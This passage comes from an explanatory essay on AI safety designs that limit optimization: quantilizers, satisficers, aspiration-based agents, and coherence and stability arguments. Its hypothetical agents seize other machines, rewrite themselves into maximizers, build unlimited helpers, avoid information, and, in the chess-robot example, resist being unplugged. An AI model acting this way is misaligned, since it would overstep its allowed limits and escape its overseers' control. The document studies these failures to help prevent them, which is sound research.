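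An agent has to pick one of its good-enough plans, so if designers don't supply a selection rule, the choice may depend on something accidental, such as the order in which the agent lists its plans. In the factory, plans A, B and D all have at least a 0.95 chance of making 100 paperclips, so only the selection rule can keep the agent from choosing plan D and seizing other machines. Random selection alone doesn't solve this. If a capable agent can think of 1,000 good-enough plans that seize machines and two that don't, a uniformly random choice will pick one that seizes machines 99.8% of the time.

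### Quantilizers

A random choice is safer if it favors plans that people would ordinarily carry out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the quantilizer on this idea. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The agent then does the following:

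1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, measured by probability and not by the number of actions.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose the factory's staff handle paperclip orders in the proportions below, and the quantilizer ranks plans by their average number of paperclips, with no cap.

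| Plan | Average paperclips | Chance with the staff | Chance with q = 0.1 | Chance with q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, turn over the whole plant | 500,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B, run one machine with care | 108.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| D, seize machines as guards | 99.99 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A, run one machine | 95 | 0.7 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Forget the order | 0 | 0.2198 | 0 | 0 |

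A maximizer with this objective always chooses plan C. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it one time in 1,000 and usually chooses plan B. As q shrinks, the quantilizer becomes more like a maximizer, and at q = 0.0001 it chooses plan C every time.

The main safety guarantee has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction q and scaling it up multiplies a probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and c(a) is never negative, then

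Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause. If the staff do $2 of damage per order on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most $20 on average, and it reaches $20 only if all the damage comes from the plans it keeps.

The proof holds whatever kind of harm c measures. A limit on taking other machines fails if the agent takes delivery vans instead, but the quantilizer's guarantee also covers the vans and anything else the manager forgot. This is its main advantage over the objectives that list what the agent must leave alone.

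No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility. To see why, suppose that only one action does harm. The guarantee then requires the agent to take that action at most 1/q times as often as the staff do. Since any action might be the harmful one, this limit has to apply to all of them. The agent does best within these limits by taking the top-ranked action as often as allowed, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A contributor to *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this result more important than the general advice to stay close to a safe way of acting.

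A satisficer can have the same protection. Suppose it draws plans from the staff's distribution until it finds one with at least a 0.95 chance of making 100 paperclips. About 78% of draws pass, so no plan becomes more than 1/0.78, or about 1.28, times as likely as it was under the staff's distribution, and the chance of choosing plan D is only about 0.00013. But the satisficer loses most of the safety that comes from imitating trusted people if their plans rarely meet the threshold. If only one plan in a million passed, the same procedure could multiply the expected harm by a million.

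### Hidden benefits and mixed results

The proof assumes that c(a) is never negative, meaning that no action has a hidden benefit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption and splits an action's true value into its proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy misses. Suppose the 10% of staff actions that score highest each have a hidden harm of 90 and the other 90% each have a hidden benefit of 10, so that the hidden part averages zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then do 90 units of hidden harm every time, although the staff it imitates do no net hidden harm on average.

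If hidden benefits have a known upper limit, the quantilizer still has the best worst-case guarantee, though that guarantee is weaker. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximizing.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In the first, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right, so a maximizer parks it on the right-hand hill. In the second, a robot should move forward, but the proxy measures how far it leans, so a maximizer leans until it falls over. In the third, a pinball game, a maximizer traps the ball between two bumpers and scores indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded runs by human players per task.

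The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true measure in all three tasks. In the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the runs, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The experiments therefore support staying near human behavior more strongly than they support picking the top part of it. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, and the agents could only approximate the distribution that the theory describes. The experiments were also small, with five training runs for each quantilizer.

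### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Records of human behavior are the natural source for a quantilizer's base distribution, but they cover only situations that people have faced, and they include people's mistakes. A quantilizer also limits risk only relative to that distribution. If one human plan in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose a catastrophic plan once in 100,000 times. That could be fine for one office, but an agent that handled ten million orders a year could cause 100 catastrophes a year.

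A language model trained to predict human text can supply a distribution to quantilize even for tasks that nobody has recorded. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that quantilizing such a model is worth the computation, because finding an output in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples but provides only as much selection as about ten yes-or-no choices. Jermyn thinks it would usually be better to use the computing power to train a bigger model for longer. Sampling the actions of very capable agents instead of ordinary people would raise performance, but those actions are riskier, and some could come from a deceptive agent.

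Developers already use best-of-n sampling, which is similar to quantilization. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler and almost as good. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee because the chance that a particular response appears among n samples is at most n times its probability in a single sample. Best-of-10 can therefore multiply expected harm by at most ten, like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. An agent can also pick at random from the best few of its samples.

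The KL penalty gives weaker protection than a quantilizer because it limits an average over responses, not how much more likely each response can become. Suppose the original model would give a disastrous response with probability 10⁻²⁰, and training raises this to 0.001. The KL divergence can be only about 0.04, even though the disaster has become 10¹⁷ times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the probability to at most 10⁻¹⁹.

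It is less clear how to build this limit into the model itself, so that it doesn't need to generate and discard many samples. One of the people behind Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization* (2024), an online reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description seems too pessimistic for single responses, where best-of-n already works, but fair for agents that make many decisions in sequence.

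### Repeated decisions

MIRI warns that quantilizers do poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose the factory's staff rent an extra machine one day in ten, and renting always ranks highest. The chance of the staff renting one 20 days in a row is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides afresh each day rents one every day, and may control most of the plant within a month. Each day's choice is at most ten times as likely as it would be with the staff, but 20 rentals in a row are 10²⁰ times as likely.

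This matters when steps that are harmless on their own add up to something harmful. If the harm done each day depends only on that day's action, the total is still at most ten times what the staff would do. The agent can avoid the problem by quantilizing over whole plans for the month, but then it needs a trusted distribution of month-long plans and can select the top tenth only once a month. Likewise, a language model that picked the better of two candidates for each word of a 500-word answer could make some answers 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely, whereas picking the better of two whole answers can at most double an answer's probability.

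### Planning for a target average

A quantilizer limits harm but doesn't promise a particular result. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several colleagues describe a method that promises a result but doesn't limit harm. The user sets a target for some total, such as the number of apples in the house, and the agent acts so that the expected total equals the target.

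Before it acts, the agent works backward from the end of the task, as Simon's house seller did, and finds the lowest and highest average totals it could still get from each state. It does the same for each action in each state. Then it repeats four steps:

1. It gives each action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
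2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
4. It acts, sees which state follows, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range.

If an action has target e and a range from L to H, its relative position is λ = (e − L)/(H − L). If the next state has a range from L′ to H′, the new target is

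e′ = L′ + λ(H′ − L′).

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there, while public transport gets it there two times out of three and otherwise leaves it with no apples. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
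| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the robot is choosing between staying at home and walking. Neither action's range includes 2.5, so staying at home gets a target of 0 and walking gets a target of 3. The robot walks with probability 5/6 and, if it walks, buys one pack, so it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

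If it considers staying at home and taking public transport, the range for public transport does include 2.5, so it takes public transport for certain. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so once it reaches the market, where it can get between 3 and 6 apples, it sets its new target a quarter of the way up that range, at 3.75. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. Since it reaches the market two times out of three, the average is 2/3 × 3.75, which is again 2.5.

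With a target of 3.5, both walking and public transport are good enough, and the robot can toss a coin to choose between them. If it walks, its target stays at 3.5. If it takes public transport and arrives, its target rises to 5.25, to make up for the times when it doesn't arrive.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the target however the agent picks its two actions. The proof also works backward. Because every possible next state gets a target at the same relative position, the average of those targets plus what the agent has just gained equals the target of the action it took. Step 3 then makes the average over the two actions equal the target of the current state.

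The proof requires that the original target be attainable, that the task be finite and never return to an earlier state, and that the agent's model of the world be correct. If the model were wrong and public transport reached the market only half the time, the robot in the second example would average 1.875 apples instead of 2.5. The result also holds only on average, which is good enough for a household that shops for apples every week but not for many tasks that happen only once.

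### Hitting the target without extreme actions

Requiring only that an agent meet its target on average provides almost no safety, as Heitzig and colleagues point out. The agent can meet any attainable target this way by tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to get as much as possible or as little as possible. If its task were to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature matched the target.

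The four steps avoid this only if the agent has moderate actions to choose from. When the current target lies outside an action's range, the action's target becomes the nearest end of that range. If the agent takes that action, it has to behave like a maximizer or a minimizer for the rest of the task. The robot that walked with a target of 3 had to buy as few apples as it could, which happened to be harmless.

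Heitzig and colleagues considered an alternative to step 1 that would avoid the ends of the ranges. It sets each action's target at the same relative position in that action's range as the current target has in the state's range. But this makes results vary even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one in total. Under the alternative, it would buy an apple with probability one half each day, ending up with none a quarter of the time and two another quarter. Under the original step 1, it always gets exactly one.

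The method's safety therefore depends on how the agent picks its two actions in step 2, which the proof does not specify. In a follow-up, Heitzig tried simple scores for moderation on another apple task. The agent has a week to collect 14 apples, and each day it can harvest up to six or eat up to six. The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two a day.

The first score penalizes an action if its target is far from the middle of the action's range, because a target near the end of a range leaves the agent little choice later. The second penalizes large harvests and large meals directly. The table shows how many apples the agent harvests if it always picks the action with the lowest penalty.

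| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the target near the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the daily amount small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Even harvest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both scores lead to the largest possible harvest on two days. Under the first, the agent rushes to finish because the middle of its range is then closest to what it still needs. Under the second, it puts off work until it has no choice. Adding the two scores helps only a little, since the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one. All three versions fail because they score each step separately, without accounting for the extra work that an easy day leaves for later.

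Dima and colleagues suggest scores that account for events further in the future. One of them, the *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried. An agent that can switch one machine on or off each hour for ten hours can produce 2¹⁰ different sequences, or 10 bits. With 50 machines it can produce 2⁵⁰⁰, or 500 bits. An agent that avoided high-scoring states would stay out of positions where a malfunction could do widespread damage. However, the score depends on the number of possible futures and not on how bad they are, so a single switch that would burn down the factory adds very little to it.

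They also suggest that the agent stay close to a default way of acting it learned from people. This makes the method more like a quantilizer, but the agent must also hit its target, so it may still have to take actions that people would hardly ever take.

### Several targets at once

Dima and colleagues also extend the algorithm to the aspiration sets described earlier, which limit several quantities together. With one quantity, the attainable averages range between those of two extreme policies (a *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state). With two quantities, such as paperclips and dollars, they form a flat shape that may have very many corners. The algorithm finds three policies whose average results form a triangle around an acceptable point, then tracks where in the triangle the target lies, which avoids computing the whole shape.

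Suppose the first policy makes nothing and costs nothing, the second makes 100 paperclips for $5, and the third averages 200 paperclips for $4. A target of 100 paperclips for $3 is exactly in the middle of this triangle. Suppose also that the third policy relies on a machine that may be faulty. When the agent finds out whether the machine works, that corner of the triangle moves and the target moves with it, as it did in the earlier example when the agent learned whether the wire had arrived.

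At each step, the agent may pick any action, perhaps the one that seems safest. It also picks one action in the direction of each corner to correct for the first action, and then gives the first action as much probability as the target allows. If the user accepts a region instead of a single point, the region can shrink as the task proceeds. An agent that starts with the goal of making at least 100 paperclips may therefore have an upper limit later, which makes it less likely to maximize than an ordinary satisficer.

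The work per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and moderately with the number of quantities. The work needed to find suitable policies is the least certain part. If the policies' results were scattered evenly in all directions, the search would take an average of 2d + 1 tries for d quantities. Dima and colleagues' tests in small random environments suggest a similar rate of growth, but they have not proved it. The corrected version of their paper, from February 2025, mentions preliminary experiments in which the agent learns the ranges for a single quantity from experience instead of calculating them.

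That would be necessary in any realistic office or factory, where nobody can write down every state. The Decision Transformer, a neural network trained on records of past behavior, already learns in a similar way. Heitzig and colleagues note that it takes a desired total as part of its input and predicts an action that leads to it. Unlike their algorithm, it has no proof that the average total will match the desired one.

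### Taking the least disruptive plan

A designer might prefer the simpler rule of choosing the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources or causes the least disruption. If disruption means the number of other people's machines a plan uses, plans A and B score 0 and plan D scores high, so the agent leaves the machines alone. This rule is well defined and gives the same result every time. It also limits how much the agent can gain by searching further, because disruption can't go below zero, whereas the number of paperclips has no upper limit.

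But the agent is optimizing again, now with the measure of disruption as the proxy. Suppose the designer improves the measure by adding the noise of the agent's own machine, so that plan A scores 1. If the agent then finds that it can pay a contractor to seize machines on its behalf, it will always choose that plan, which scores 0 because the measure counts only what the agent does itself. Minimizing cost has a similar problem. An agent that picks the cheapest plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success will drop every safeguard it can until the chance is barely 0.95, and if its model is too optimistic by 0.02, the real chance is 0.93.

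Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing their safety scores for this reason. They propose a softer rule that picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−βg), where g is the action's penalty and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Suppose plans A, B and D have penalties of 0, 0.1 and 3. The agent picks plan D about once in 40 times with β = 1 and about once in 14,000 times with β = 3. As β grows further, the rule approaches minimization.

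Here too, the risk grows with the number of bad plans. If the agent can think of 1,000 versions of plan D, the chance that it picks one of them is about 7% with β = 3 and 96% with β = 1. A quantilizer doesn't have this weakness, because thinking of more ways to seize machines doesn't make the staff any more likely to seize them.

The designer can combine the two approaches by setting a threshold for disruption as well as for success, then drawing plans from the staff's distribution until one passes both tests. In the factory, this leaves plans A and B. If the disruption measure misses something about one of them, such as the contractor, the agent will still choose that plan only about 1.3 times as often as the staff would. The threshold also rules out any bad habit of the staff's that the measure detects. The protection is weaker if few of the staff's plans pass both tests, or if the agent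 makes a long series of choices whose effects add up.

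## Are the preferences coherent, and will the agent keep its limit?

A selection rule limits an agent only while the agent keeps using it. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor could replace the rule with a search for the highest score. Critics give two reasons to expect this. First, some satisficers have inconsistent preferences, which could cause such large losses that the agents or their developers would remove the inconsistency. Second, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way for an agent to reach its threshold.

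### The consistency axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, ranks plans by the expected value of some utility function. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states them in roughly this form, for any plans L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent either prefers one of L and M or is indifferent between them.
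- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, it will give up M for a gamble between L and N when L is likely enough, and keep M when N is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble between L and N to a gamble between M and N with the same odds.

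Capped utility, the all-or-nothing score and the saturating utility satisfy all four, because an agent that uses one of them maximizes the expected value of a bounded function. An agent can therefore be consistent and still place no value on a 101st paperclip.

Problems arise when the threshold applies to an average. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that averages at least 100 paperclips, and gets as close as it can if no plan does. It acts as if maximizing min(E[X], 100), where X is the number of paperclips. This gives every plan a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. It also satisfies continuity, but it violates independence. The agent prefers a plan that makes 100 paperclips to one that makes none. But if a coin flip decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or 1,000 paperclips are delivered instead, the averages become 550 and 500. Both are good enough, so the agent no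 longer has a preference. Similarly, the agent is indifferent between plans that make 200 and 100 paperclips, but if each has only a half chance of going ahead, they average 100 and 50, and it prefers the first.

Requiring a minimum probability of success causes the same problem. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent prefers a plan with a 0.96 chance of success to one with a 0.94 chance. If each plan has a 0.5 chance of being replaced by one that is certain to succeed, the chances rise to 0.98 and 0.97. Both are now above the threshold, so the agent no longer prefers the first plan.

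A threshold set as a share of the best available option makes an agent's indifference intransitive. Suppose an agent accepts anything worth at least 90% of the best option. It is indifferent between options worth 10 and 9, and also between 9 and 8.5, since 90% of 9 is 8.1. But between 10 and 8.5 it accepts only 10, since the threshold is then 9.

### What inconsistency can cost

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three switches the academic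 has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

An academic who saw this coming would refuse the second switch, so Gustafsson gives a version that works on people who plan ahead. The dean asks for $20 now to settle on the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. The academic would accept the assistant post if it came to that, and so would accept the associate post first. The academic prefers paying $20 for the full professorship to ending up with the associate post, and therefore pays, although refusing every offer would have kept the same contract for free.

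The agent with the 90% rule is at some risk too. It may swap 10 for 9 and then 9 for 8.5, since it is indifferent each time, and it will then pay 0.1 to get back to 10. But it can protect itself by refusing to trade between options it considers equally good. The academic can't do that, because the academic strictly prefers each of the dean's offers.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics. One answer is that the AI could otherwise be exploited. Bales reconstructs this argument and rejects every step. In the reconstruction, an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a guaranteed loss, and advanced AI systems will avoid such losses because much work and competition will go into making them competent. They will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility,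 which is supposed to help people predict what they will do.

Nobody has found a way to guarantee a loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some bad outcome, however small. That may be unwise, but the agent does avoid the risk in return. This gap in the argument doesn't help most of the satisficers described above, because they violate independence, and Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money pump against agents that do.

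Bales's doubts about whether AI systems will avoid exploitation are more useful to them. Company boards that vote by majority can have cyclic preferences like the academic's, and they survive in ruthless markets. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants. Someone in that position could often also cheat a perfectly consistent agent, for instance by lying. Consistency also takes computing power and development effort that could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably move closer to expected-utility maximization, especially where exploitation is a serious danger, but won't necessarily get very close.

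His last objection is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value having each one at a particular time. Of his objections, this one matters most for sufficiency objectives. Even if the exploitation argument succeeded, it would only show that an agent will maximize something, which could be a capped score. That might be a reason for a designer to move the threshold from the average to the score, but not for the agent to want a million paperclips.

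Developers do release capable systems that are open to exploitation. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models how likely stock returns were to fall in various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 for two neighboring ranges but 0.82 for the two combined. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on each narrow range for a total of 78 cents, sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 82 cents, and make about 3 cents whatever happened (the prices given here are rounded). The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to about 20% for the least consistent. Each question went to a separate session, so a model couldn't check one answer against another, and the test covered forecasts, not goals.

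A companion paper, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), proposes penalizing inconsistency during training and cites evidence that training and longer reasoning both reduce it. Andrews stresses that a consistent model can still have a terrible objective. A designer who adopts the proposal should also check that the penalty doesn't punish an agent for having a limit. One of the tests checks whether some *strictly increasing* utility function fits a model's financial choices, but capped utility stops increasing at the cap. An agent that reached its cap and spent the leftover money at random could fail the test, even though nobody could exploit this to take anything it cares about.

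### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the second reason to expect an agent to lose its limit. Compare two agents with the same utility U that differ only in how they choose. The maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U, if the maximizer acts] ≥ E[U, if the satisficer acts].

If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer, which would use that strategy or a better one. Rewriting itself is the easier route when the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish the agent for being a maximizer.

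This argument shows that a satisficer may *accept* the change, but not that it wants to change, as the post's title claims. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. A paperclip maximizer, for example, is stable in caring only about paperclips. A satisficer will approve another satisficer as its successor, but it may also approve a maximizer, so its way of choosing isn't stable.

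A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would take the 9 because they meet her target. The table compares this with holding out for 10, as a maximizer would.

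| Strategy after winning | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Average | Average with each result capped at 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the first prize | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Hold out for the second | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |

Before the toss, staying a satisficer gives Sally an average of 8.5, which is too low, and becoming a maximizer gives her exactly 9, so she rewrites herself to become one.

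Her problem is the failure of independence, playing out over time. Once she has won, 9 and 10 are equally good, because both meet the target. Before the toss, each prize comes with an equal chance of 8, and they are no longer equally good. So the choice she would make after winning undermines the plan she needs beforehand. An outsider could profit by offering to lock in her refusal of the 9 for a quarter of a paperclip. She would have reason to pay, because she would average 8.75 instead of 8.5, although she could refuse the 9 herself for free.

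### Which satisficers have a reason to change?

An agent that already meets its threshold doesn't need to rewrite itself. If a 0.95 chance of 100 paperclips is enough, the factory agent can run plan A and stay as it is. But becoming a maximizer would also meet the threshold, so the goal doesn't rule it out. Armstrong adds that, like Sally, an agent may be unable to reach its target while it remains a satisficer. This is another reason to choose a threshold that ordinary plans can easily meet.

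A bounded score removes Sally's motive to rewrite herself. If she counts at most 9 paperclips in each outcome, both strategies average 8.5, as the last column shows, so she gains nothing by it. The factory agent may even have a reason to refuse to rewrite itself. A successor that maximized the uncapped number of paperclips would choose plan C, which has a capped utility of 50, whereas the agent can get 99.99 from plan D. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves more generally that, with a suitably defined value function, every optimal policy is essentially one that doesn't modify itself. The definition matters because an agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have *later* could give itself one that is easy to satisfy.

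One critic of Armstrong's post compared his satisficer to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes. The critic wanted the limit inside the utility function. Armstrong replied that this makes the agent a maximizer with a bounded utility, and the two agreed that their dispute was mainly about words. For a designer, though, where the limit is placed determines whether the agent has a motive to remove it. Forethought likewise argues that its saturating curve should be stable because it satisfies all four axioms.

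A cap still gives weaker protection than this suggests. Suppose an uncapped successor would make 100 paperclips with probability 0.9999 and then continue to a million. Building it has a capped expected utility of 99.99, the same as plan D, so the agent is indifferent between the two. If building the successor took less effort, and the objective penalized effort even slightly, the agent would build it.

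Sally could also keep her threshold on the average and choose a whole policy before the toss. *On The Independence Axiom* explains the options using Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and, at each choice, considers only what can still happen. An agent that drops the second condition can violate independence without being open to money pumps, as long as it sticks to its plan. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

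Sally can keep to her plan without acting against her preferences, because after winning she is just as happy with 10 as with 9. She therefore avoids the usual objection to resolute choice, that the agent must either act against its preferences when the time comes or change them. Gustafsson also thinks resolute choice is a poor way to escape money pumps. Like Sally, any agent that maximizes min(E[U], t) avoids a conflict between its plan and its preferences. If it strictly prefers one option at a later point, that option has the higher average utility, so taking it can't lower the average of the whole plan. The agent may be indifferent between keeping and breaking the plan, but it never prefers to break it.

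Heitzig and colleagues' algorithm, from the project introduced in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, keeps to the plan automatically. Before the toss, Sally's possible averages run from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she wins, the range becomes 9 to 10 and her target moves to the new top, 10, so she refuses the first prize without rewriting anything.

Armstrong concluded, however, that a satisficer that chooses whole policies would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. Sally does so because only the maximizer's strategy reaches her target of 9. With a target of 8.8, she would need to hold out only 60% of the time, and with a target of 8.5 she could always take the first prize. How closely a satisficer resembles a maximizer therefore depends on how demanding its target is. Armstrong also warned that an agent unable to work out every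 policy in advance might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution.

### Designs that refuse to become maximizers

An ordinary satisficer can accept a maximizer because a higher average never counts against a plan. In 2017 Armstrong looked at designs in which a higher average can count against one. The doubly bounded satisficer in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because the maximizer's average might exceed its upper bound, or into a minimizer, because the minimizer's average might fall below its lower bound.

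However, its choices can be odd. In the earlier case of two random numbers between 0 and 1, one policy is to take the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise to choose at random. This averages 25/48 (Armstrong's figure of 19/48 is a slip), so it suits an agent with a narrow band around that value. The agent takes 0.9 over 0.6, but chooses at random between 0.9 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.4. No utility function explains all three choices, because an agent that was indifferent between 0.4 and each of the other numbers would also have to be indifferent between 0.9 and 0.6.

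*Agents that don't become maximisers* generalizes the design to agents that maximize f(E[U]), where f rises in some places and falls in others. In its main example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an average between 4 and 6. One action, selected at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent picks from the other two. If it has to fix a definite choice for each pair in advance, only two policies work. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Both are cyclic, like the academic's preferences. Every consistent ranking gives an average outside the target range; always taking the higher utility, for example, averages about 8.3.

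This agent can avoid the cycle by waiting to see which action disappears. It then takes the action worth 5 if it can, and otherwise tosses a coin between those worth 0 and 10. But if the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, waiting may leave it with only 0 and 4, and no mixture of those averages more than 4. It then has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand to follow a cyclic policy. So the agent isn't reflectively stable, although it resists becoming a maximizer of U. Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn into something else very quickly.

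Such agents may also prefer ignorance. In Armstrong's example, an agent wants its degree of belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would show whether the claim is true. If its belief is already in that range, it is better off not watching. If its belief is 0.3, it might have a fool watch the video and describe it vaguely. The agent can't expect the description to raise its belief on average, but it can choose how widely the result varies. A report that moved its belief to 0.5 one time in five and to 0.25 otherwise would keep the average at 0.3 and give it a 20% chance of landing in the range. Information can't hurt an agent that is able to rewrite itself first, since it could make itself ignore what it learns. For an agent that can't rewrite itself, learning the truth may count as a failure, which is a problem if its task includes checking whether the office has its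 paperclips.

### Helpers without a limit

An agent that never changes its own code can still build or hire something else to do the work. Commenters on Armstrong's 2011 post pointed out that a simple way to reach a threshold may be to create a maximizing helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may keep going after the satisficer has reached its threshold. A helper that isn't a maximizer can also be dangerous, for example a paperclip machine that copies itself.

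Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and builds a powerful AI because that is less work than doing the job. A limit on the agent's own effort would not stop it from building such a helper, so Arbital proposes counting the helper's efforts as the agent's. But it is hard to decide what counts as a helper. A thermostat also pushes part of the world toward a chosen state, and a rule against building anything that does this would forbid a lot of useful equipment. The same problem arises inside the agent's reasoning, where a step that picks the top-ranked candidate is as easy to write as one that picks a good candidate at random.

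An upper limit on the outcome helps if it covers everything the helper makes. If the target is 100 to 105 paperclips, a helper that makes a million misses it, so the agent has a reason to give the helper a limit or switch it off. But if the objective counts only the paperclips that exist on Friday, overproduction that starts on Saturday doesn't count against the agent. The target also doesn't limit how much steel or money the helper collects without making paperclips.

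The quantilizer's guarantee also covers helpers, so if the factory's staff would hardly ever build an unlimited helper, the agent would rarely build one either. According to Arbital, this is the design's main attraction, since a quantilizer isn't equally willing to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build a more powerful optimizer. But as with the rented machines, an agent that quantilizes each day's choice separately could still assemble an unlimited helper from parts the staff often order.

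## Does an agent with a limited goal still gather resources?

An agent that keeps its goal limited and builds no helper can still end up controlling a great deal. Money, computing power, energy and influence help with nearly any task, so an agent may gather them for a goal that doesn't mention them. AI researchers call this *instrumental resource acquisition*. In the factory, plan D seizes other machines only because this raises the chance of making 100 paperclips from 0.95 to 0.9999. Some AI safety researchers think an agent always has a reason like this to gather more, even if its goal is very small.

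### More certainty and more protection

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several "drives" that advanced AI systems will have unless designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess while unplugged. It would also try to steal resources, because they would help it play and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them.

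Omohundro later argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more. For an agent with a limited goal, the dispute is about whether more resources would still help once the agent has, say, 100 paperclips.

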